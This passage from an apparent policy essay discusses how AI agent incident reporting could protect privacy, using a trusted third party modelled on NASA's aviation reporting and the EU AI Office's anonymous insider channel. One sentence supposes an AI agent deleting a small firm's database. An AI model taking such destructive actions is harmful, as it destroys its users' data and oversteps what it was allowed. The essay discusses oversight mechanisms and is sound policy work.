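Privacy is easier to protect when reporting costs than when reporting causes. Activity logs can contain prompts, emails and passwords, but a record of loss bands, hours and factors can leave them out. The company can keep the logs until an investigator has a reason to see them. A date, an industry and a loss band could still identify a firm as well known as PocketOS. Statistical offices reduce this risk by publishing only totals that combine enough respondents.

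A trusted third party could hold the records, as NASA does for the aviation regulator. The third party would know who filed each report, so it could ask follow-up questions, merge duplicates and match losses to developers' task counts, but it would pass on only anonymous results. The AI Office already runs something similar for insiders. According to Help Net Security, staff and contractors of AI companies can report anonymously and answer questions through a secure inbox. The office also has a public complaints tool, but it requires identification and doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. If an agent deletes a small firm's database, the firm can't use the anonymous channel unless it has a professional connection to the AI company.

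NASA's role works partly because the agency cannot punish pilots. The AI Office can fine the companies that would report to it, so a statistics office or research institute might receive more candid answers. Whichever body took on the role would also need legal authority to collect task counts from developers, since mostly those with good numbers would volunteer them.
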